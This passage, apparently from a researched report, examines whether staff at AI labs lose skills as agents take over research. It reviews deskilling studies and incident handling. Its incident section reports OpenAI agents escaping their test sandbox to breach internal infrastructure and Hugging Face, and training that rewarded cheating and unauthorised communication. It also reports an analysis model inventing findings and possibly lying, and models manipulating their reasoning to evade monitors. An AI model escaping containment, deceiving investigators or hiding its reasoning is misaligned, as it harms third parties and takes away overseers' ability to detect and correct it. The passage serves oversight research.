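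Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations enough access to monitor such measurements. The evaluators could check whether a published number is right, though Anthropic would presumably still decide which details outsiders may read.

### Moving Claude to a new chip

In the three-day move to AMD's chips that Anthropic described to its investors, a model applied specialist know-how. Each family of chips needs its own software, including kernels, which are small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. In Willison's transcript, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown says that Mythos did the job with "basically no human intervention" and that Claude adapted or wrote almost all the kernels.

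Engineers who write fast kernels have traditionally relied on a lot of experience. They have to know how a chip moves data between its memories, which operations can overlap, and where the manufacturer's documentation is misleading. A model that can do this work without their help has the ability in practice, whether it learned what they know or found another way.

The task suited a machine in several ways. Claude already ran on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so Mythos presumably had working versions to adapt. It could time the new kernels and compare their results with those of the old ones, so each attempt gave it clear feedback. The earlier engineers also had to work out how to support several kinds of chip in the first place, and some of what they learned was probably in the code by 2026. The difference between three days and several months therefore isn't a clean measure of how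 a model compares with a team of specialists.

Brown also did not tell investors how efficient the first version was or how much work followed. Getting a model to run on a chip is easier than getting it to run correctly in every case. Willison recalls an earlier postmortem in which Anthropic described bugs that affected only its deployments on Google's chips.

The port also changes who learns from the work. Dozens of engineers who spend months on a new chip learn a lot about it, including which approaches failed and which parts of their code they don't trust. After a three-day port with almost no human involvement, Anthropic has the kernels but may have nobody with that experience. If a subtle fault appears a year later, its engineers can ask a model to investigate, but that would help less if they had reason to distrust the model's answer.

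### Fewer questions for colleagues

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Daily new posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Agents' output in the technical help category grew over the same months, so researchers were probably asking agents many of the questions.

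An Anthropic employee described a similar change. Work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors between humans", such as helping someone get a script running, and each favour left a small debt and made the two people more aware of each other. The employee said that Claude is faster and creates no debt, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

People who ask a question often learn more than the answer. Suppose a researcher asks at office hours why an evaluation keeps crashing. The engineer fixes the crash, then mentions that nobody on the team trusts that evaluation any more, or looks surprised that the researcher is running it on such a small model. The researcher didn't know to ask about either. After many such conversations, a newcomer has what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge: what results colleagues find convincing, how much variation they tolerate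 and whose doubts to take seriously.

The engineer also learns from being asked. When five people bring the same problem in one week, the engineer may notice a fault in the system that none of them has recognised. If all five ask an agent instead, each may get a workaround and the fault may remain.

Perhaps little of value has been lost. Many support questions are about an error message or the name of a setting, and the person who answers would rather be doing something else. An agent can read the logs and answer immediately, at any hour. Basic questions are also less embarrassing to ask an agent, so people may ask more of them. OpenAI's engineers spent the time they saved by ending their sessions on the systems themselves, which might prevent some of the problems people used to bring.

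Both accounts could be true, but of different conversations. OpenAI's account of its office hours and support channel mostly concerns troubleshooting, where a good answer usually matters more than the company of the person giving it. But researchers who stop coming with routine questions also miss unplanned remarks. A drop in posts doesn't show whether a newcomer has learned the team's standards elsewhere or hasn't learned them at all.

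Agents might pass on some of those standards themselves if a lab trains them on its internal discussions. A support channel is useful training data because it records experienced people correcting one another. As people use the channel less, the lab collects fewer of these exchanges and more conversations between one researcher and a machine.

### Fewer comments on each line of code

Engineers also learn from each other through code review. Before a team merges a proposed change, called a pull request, a colleague reads it and can comment on particular lines. A comment might point out a bug, ask why the author chose one method over another, or explain a convention. Reviews at frontier labs are private, but Bodkin and colleagues studied reviews in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common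 use, with the nine months to June 2026.

People still reviewed most changes. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, roughly the same as in 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower when AI had helped write the code, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors.

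What fell was the amount that reviewers wrote about each line:

comments per thousand lines = 1,000 × human comments ÷ lines changed

In early 2024 the rate was about 4 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 it had fallen to about 1.4 for pull requests with detected AI use and 1.8 for the rest.

The comment rate may have fallen because reviewers were spreading the same effort over much more code. Over the same period, the median regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700, or 2.8 times as many. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the code grew that much, the rate would have fallen to 35 percent of its old level. The observed rates fell to 36 and 46 percent.

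Other explanations are more benign. Agents may produce cleaner code that needs fewer review comments, or an automated reviewer may catch the obvious mistakes first. Authors may also have discussed the code with an agent before submitting it. Bodkin and colleagues also counted generated files as code, and people have little reason to comment on those files.

The comparison between AI and non-AI code is weak because many AI tools leave no trace. The researchers found signs of AI in only 17 percent of pull requests from the second quarter of 2026, and they treat this as a minimum. The "non-AI" group must contain a good deal of AI-written code, which could be why its comment rate fell almost as far as the AI group's.

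Forty-two accounts had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but less than 30 percent by spring 2026. The typical rate in projects that were active throughout the study was higher, at 40 percent. The 42 accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5 to 15 percent. Bodkin and colleagues did not establish whether the accounts used AI, so this is evidence about high-volume automation in general.

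Frontier labs may review their code more carefully than open-source projects because their mistakes have worse consequences, or less carefully because they rely more on agents. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for using Claude. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so a drop in human review comments doesn't necessarily mean that more bugs get through, but it does give engineers fewer chances to learn how the rest of the system works.

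### Supervision and understanding

Anthropic has published figures on how it supervises its agents. In August 2026 a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. According to IT之家, another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. People review about 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority. Machines therefore do most of the supervision as well as much of the work. Reading 50 transcripts a week may be enough to investigate the most suspicious behaviour, but it can't give staff a general understanding of what the agents are building.

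Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the measurements both companies publish addresses whether staff understand the work. They consider the rate of human intervention the closest substitute. At Anthropic, staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less often for a year, including on the hardest tasks. Better models would produce this trend, and rising success rates suggest that they explain much of it. But people who had stopped reading the code would also intervene less, and the log entry is the same whether an engineer checks an agent's work thoroughly and finds nothing wrong or approves it unread.

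## Experiments and field studies of human skill loss

The worry that people lose the skills they hand to machines is much older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers don't know how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. The operators also have to take over when the automation fails, but they get out of practice when they no longer run the plant by hand, so they are less able to handle an emergency than they used to be.

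Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned to run it manually, but that later generations would lack that experience. Anthropic's "paradox of supervision" is much the same problem in coding. NASA researcher Casner (2014) described the problem in airline pilots, who may suddenly need reasoning and control skills they have lost through disuse.

Researchers often use "deskilling" for several effects. Beginners who hand their work to a machine may never form the skill. Experts may lose their skill from lack of use, or they may keep it but stop paying full attention because the machine usually catches what they miss. A lapse of attention should end soon after people realise that the machine is off, whereas a faded skill takes practice to rebuild. To measure fading, researchers need to know how well the same people performed before they relied on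 the machine, and have to wait long enough for the skill to fade.

### A new library in 35 minutes

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn a new skill when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. After a warm-up, the engineers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. All of them had a short explanation of the concepts and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the instructions encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

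The engineers who used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those who coded by hand averaged 67 percent. Anthropic, which ran the study, described the AI users' scores as "17% lower", but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score. The AI users finished the coding task in about 23 minutes and the hand-coders in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

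Researchers compare results like this across studies with a measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average without AI − average with AI) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person. In this trial, the engineers who coded by hand scored on average 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who used AI (*d* = 0.74). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77 percent of the engineers who coded by hand would have beaten the average AI user.

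The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, and the gap was widest in debugging. Anthropic suspects that the hand-coders learned more about debugging because they made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them. If so, the assistant removed the part of the work that taught the most. Debugging is also one of the skills people need most to check an agent's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant.

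| What the engineers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
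| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven engineers who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the hand-coders and took no longer. But the groups were tiny, and the engineers chose their own methods, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen to ask about concepts and might have scored well anyway.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that the trial's assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already old, and that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand. Without the retypers, AI users were 25 percent faster, so the trial is poor evidence about speed. But retyping doesn't explain the gap in learning, because the retypers' quiz scores were as low as those of people who pasted the code.

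Goedecke also argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn as much overall if they do more tasks:

learning per hour = learning per task × tasks per hour

If quiz scores are a fair measure of learning, the AI users learned about three quarters as much per task. To learn as much overall as those without AI, they would have had to do a third more tasks in the same time, but they were only fast enough to do about 9 percent more. Engineers with a modern agent might easily do a third more. But this calculation assumes that learning adds up from one task to the next, and engineers who let agents fix every error get no practice at debugging, however many tasks the agents finish.

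The trial tested a skill that none of its participants had yet learned, so it can't show whether senior AI researchers will forget how to debug. It is more relevant to senior staff facing something new, such as an unfamiliar chip or a large program that agents wrote, and to the junior staff who will eventually replace them. But participants took the quiz straight after the task, and a low score that day may not mean a weaker engineer a year later.

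### Understanding code that an agent wrote

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial answered requests in a sidebar. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits the user's files directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, but with a larger board and two moves per turn. Half had the agent, and the other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. In two unannounced tests, the students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory and had 20 minutes to add features without the agent.

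The students who used the agent built the first version faster and more accurately, but understood it much less well (*d* > 0.8). They were slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent were worse at adding features.

Students could review the agent's edits before accepting them. Those who accepted changes one file at a time answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who let the changes through by sending their next request. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. Only 27 students used the agent, so the comparison between the two groups of reviewers is tentative. But the results suggest that people understand code less well when they read it than when they write it, and people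 who supervise agents spend most of their time reading.

Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better even when the agent wrote it, which is mildly encouraging for senior researchers. But with the agent, weaker students produced first versions as good as those of stronger students, so a manager could not have told from the website alone who understood the code.

The students knew they understood less but still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

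High-school students show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which about a thousand of them practised mathematics. Students with access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the others on the practice problems, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version of GPT-4 designed to guide students reduced the harm.

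Lower scores after AI is removed can also come from reduced effort. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults fraction problems for about 15 minutes, with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used AI solved 57 percent and the others 74 percent. The AI users also skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers, so the AI group may have kept more of them.

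Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone without AI at the start. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent (*d* = 0.20), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The 61 percent of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. Adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI users had probably missed some practice, and perhaps some no longer felt like working the problems out. They earned no money for correct answers, whereas a senior researcher with a failing training run has a strong reason to keep trying.

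### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Experienced doctors are a closer match for senior researchers because they developed their skills before AI arrived. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Hospitals often judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, the clinics switched it on only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. The researchers compared the three months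 before the AI arrived with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were getting used to the AI.

| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

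The clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which made room for more patients from the clinics' waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period.

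The last row of the table is another reason to suspect that something besides skill had changed. Doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although AI usually raises detection rates. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the heavier workload may have affected every examination. This difference could also be chance, or doctors who had come to rely on the AI may have looked less carefully even when it was on.

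Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors probably became less motivated and less focused without AI. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, though patients would be just as badly off.

A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this one study. A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI,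 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, which was not clearly better than their original rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the loss disappears when people give up AI altogether, it was mostly a lapse of attention. But AI had made no difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors even while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial included only six of them, so it could also have missed a moderate loss.

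Senior AI researchers are more like the Polish doctors in that they still use agents every day. An engineer checking a loss curve that an agent is already monitoring may look less carefully, just as a doctor might. The comparison is weaker for research taste. Doctors search for the same few kinds of growth thousands of times, and learn from the laboratory whether they were right about each one they remove. Researchers make far fewer decisions about what to study and may wait years to learn whether they chose well.

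### How fast pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of such tests. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly well on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned these skills thoroughly. But they were much worse at remembering procedures, tracking which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

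Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether automation had a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off various automatic systems. Only two of the pilots ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to move the controls turned off, but the group still flew reasonably well by hand.

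The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks than with hand-flying. None of them practised navigating with the older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. When they had to use it, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 32 occasions. Those errors averaged nearly 4,700 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet in the hand-flying tests. A pilot who is almost a mile off has probably lost track of the procedure rather than handled the aircraft clumsily. The pilots also struggled to recognise instrument failures after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings.

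About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds had wandered from the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and about 7 percent of the time with both the autopilot and the guidance display off. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew also tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. The study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill each had lost.

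Finer measurements show that hand-flying skill fades too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. This is a warning to senior researchers that a long career does not replace recent practice.

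Pilots may also fail to notice the loss. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone. They flew all five below the standard for a US airline licence, but believed they were still highly skilled, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the study.

Regulators have responded mainly by requiring or encouraging practice. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but no more than six months if they want to fly on instruments, which takes more thinking. These limits fit the finding that thinking skills fade faster. However, any recent flying counts toward them, even if automation does most of it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration therefore urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow.

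Such advice can conflict with how airlines monitor their pilots. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that small deviations will trigger an alert in the airline's monitoring system. Most respondents also thought that simulator training could not replace practice on real flights. Frontier labs may create a similar problem if they judge engineers by how much they produce, since an engineer who spends a day debugging by hand will seem less productive than colleagues who use agents.

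The skills that faded fastest in pilots are fairly similar to those AI researchers need when agents fail. An engineer who takes over a failing training run has to remember what the agents have already tried, decide what to do next and notice when a measurement is wrong. But pilots practise fixed procedures that regulators can test, whereas AI methods change so quickly that some of what a researcher forgets in a year would have been obsolete anyway.

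### People who learned from AI

Professional Go players have improved since AI surpassed them. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players soon began to study with similar programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to score more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

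Go players use AI differently from engineers who delegate their coding. A program can show a player a better move after a practice game, but the player has to choose every tournament move without it. Competition therefore keeps testing players' skill and gives them a strong reason to understand the program's choices. Go programs also give an immediate and reliable estimate of how good a move is, which AI researchers don't have when they choose a research problem.

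AI has also helped people learn in other studies where they did the practice themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. Six doctors are too few to settle much. The AI only marked areas on the screen, so the trainees still had to handle the instrument and decide what they were seeing.

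### The skills that senior staff still use

Experience seems to help people who work with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how well the user understood the task. The model could verify success, for example because the code passed its tests, in 15 percent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 percent of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without writing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

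Knowledge of the subject mattered more for success than a background in programming. An accountant who knows which rules a script must follow counts as an expert on that task even without knowing Python. People in software jobs had verified success in 30 percent of sessions, compared with 26 percent for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond novice level, and deep expertise added only a little more.

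The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link between them. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a user may look less expert simply because the session went badly. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but this doesn't remove the problem.

These results suggest that human expertise is still valuable when people work with agents, but they don't show that people keep their expertise while doing so. If anything, they give labs more reason to worry about losing it, because a researcher whose knowledge had faded would get worse work out of the same agent.

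In a typical session in the study, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. If senior researchers work this way, they get plenty of practice at setting direction and little at writing or debugging code. Their engineering skill might then fade while their research taste survives, though taste may depend on hands-on work. The Marin engineers who decided to stop patching their failing run had tried the patches themselves, and a researcher who had only read an agent's summary might not have known when to stop.

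Long-term evidence is scarce. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of skills fading than any of the short trials, but it concerns one group and ordinary office procedures. For programmers, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) notes that long-term evidence is limited even on how professionals experience AI tools. The study follows engineers over time but focuses on what they say about their work, and pilots' confidence in their own flying is a reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

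Tests of today's senior researchers might also be too reassuring about the future. Most of them learned to build models before agents could do much of the work, just as the first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described had once been manual operators. Even if these researchers have lost very little, the people now joining the labs may never develop the same skills.

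## Incident reports: who could stop, repair and resume automated research

Unaided skill matters most when agents go wrong and people have reason to distrust the agents' account of the problem. To take back control, people have to notice a fault in automated research, stop the research, explain the fault so they know what to repair, repair it, and carry on with less reliance on the agents. Each of these five steps takes different knowledge.

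| Step | What people need to know |
|---|---|
| Notice | What normal work looks like, and which departures from it matter |
| Explain | How the agents, code and machines fit together, well enough to find a cause or judge someone else's account of it |
| Stop | What is running, where it is running and who may switch it off |
| Repair | What to change, and how to tell whether the change worked |
| Resume with less reliance on agents | How to do enough of the work without them |

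A lab can stop a run before anyone knows what is wrong with it, so the steps don't always come in this order. Stopping probably depends least on tacit knowledge, because a lab can write down what is running and who has the authority to end it. Resuming depends on it most, because people would have to take over work that agents had been doing, and records alone might not be enough, as the makers of Fogbank discovered.

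### A repair that lasted a day

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent getting around its restrictions in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the right set of tests. But according to a longer OpenAI technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

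On 5 July responders found a more serious breach in an internal service. They rebuilt the service, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

The leaders handling the July breach did not grasp the importance of behaviour that other staff had already seen. In Collins's terms this was relational tacit knowledge, since a colleague could have told them. The advice of 27 June is harder to classify, because the on-call staff had the main facts but misjudged how serious they were. Skilled people might have made the same mistake, since OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of agents attacked a system without authorisation, so nobody had experience of one. The misjudgement is therefore weak evidence of deskilling.

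The repair probably failed because the explanation behind it was too narrow. Staff fixed a fault in one piece of software, but the agents were still inclined to look for ways around their restrictions.

### Stopping and restarting

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later an alert at OpenAI set off a new investigation, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found they were probably dealing with the same incident. OpenAI ended the tests and temporarily shut down its container service, which supplies the isolated computers that agents use in training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, at first allowing no outside network access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

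OpenAI reports that teams still ran experiments on models of the Astra class, then its newest, between 20 July and 6 August, but used most of the computing for these experiments to test the new safeguards. Stopping all the work also required knowing which models were in use. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on the family of research models behind the incident had ended, but they later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

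On 7 August OpenAI also restricted Astra to more secure environments, for a separate reason. Early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, as the company's safety policy defines them. Over the following week the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

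These percentages are enough to work out how much the total changed. If *A* is the computing that Astra-class models had before the restriction and *B* is what all the others had, then

0.172 × *B* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *B* was nearly three times *A*. Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers seem to have moved their experiments to models that the new rules did not cover.

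OpenAI's caution delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold in late August while staff did smaller runs to check the safeguards. These measures limited which models OpenAI trained and where, but they did not make researchers do more of the work themselves. The median researcher's use of coding agents rose most steeply after late July.

The company has since been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. This makes stopping depend less on judgement, because the on-call staff in June had to recognise a danger nobody had seen before, whereas under the new rule they would pause unless they could rule it out. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down the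 work automatically, which would be faster but would give staff less practice at deciding whether to stop.

### Investigators who needed agents

OpenAI's staff investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, which checked the main findings. To learn how the behaviour had developed, they used AI monitors to review millions of records from training and testing. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

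*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a separate inquiry by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each and more than 30 working years for all of them.

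The three investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Sol was itself under investigation, since it had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators often had to defer to them. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously.

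Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation as quickly without AI.

The investigators still knew enough to catch some of the mistakes and change their instructions. To check whether their data was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. The results suggested that they had records from the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Experienced researchers can use such checks to test a conclusion without reading all the evidence behind it, but they have to know which checks to make.

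The inquiry did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. Shortly before its staff began work at OpenAI, METR had called for fuller inquiries after such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such inquiries could take weeks or months.

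OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. It concluded only that this may have contributed to what happened in July.

Hugging Face also used AI to end the attack, with help from a different developer's model, an open-weight Chinese one, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A lab that distrusts its own agents could likewise use an outside model, which would have less connection to the suspect agents, though models from different companies may share some weaknesses.

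Monitoring may become less useful too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company's ability to rely on reading chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

### The crashed training jobs

A routine upgrade at Anthropic caused a crash that stopped tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the fault in about two hours. Nobody suspected agents of causing it. Anthropic says Claude could reliably reproduce the crash before confirming the fix, which is good evidence that Claude had found the real cause.

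Noticing the crashes took no special skill, and the engineer could tell that the repair had worked because the jobs ran again. Claude did the hard part, which was explaining why the jobs were crashing, so the episode is evidence of the model's diagnostic skill and not of the staff's.

Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days, which implies that its engineers could have done it themselves. They may well have been able to, but the estimate presumably rests on experience from before they handed such faults to Claude. If the same work would now take them a week, nobody would find out until they had to do it themselves. The engineer may have learned a lot by following Claude's tests, but the jobs would have restarted even if they hadn't.

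### What insiders no longer read

An Anthropic employee said they had "no idea what I've been up to anymore" on days when everything breaks "and I don't understand why". Two people at OpenAI have made similar remarks about their own work.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, was an early developer of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Selsam's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) is mainly a warning about future models, but it also describes how research at the company is changing. In a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Selsam writes that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take "true ownership" of work that models drive, and that they increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Selsam now barely looks at raw code.

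Bodkin and colleagues also quote posts on X by an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another had produced. Roon added that this was recent and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

These are three people's impressions, and Selsam was arguing that AI is dangerous. But they fit the fall in review comments on open-source AI projects, and people plausibly read less when agents write more. The remarks are weaker evidence about what staff could do if they had to. Selsam mentions both ability and will, and a researcher who has only lost the will to read code can start again the same afternoon, while one who has lost the ability may need months of practice.

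### Why agents are not like compilers

The best reason to be relaxed about what Selsam and roon describe is the comparison with compilers, which holds for some tasks. Programmers left machine code to compilers decades ago, stopped reading it and did not lose control of their computers. Researchers who leave code to agents may only be taking the next step. But compilers and research agents differ in how exactly people specify the work, whether they can repeat it and how well they can test it.

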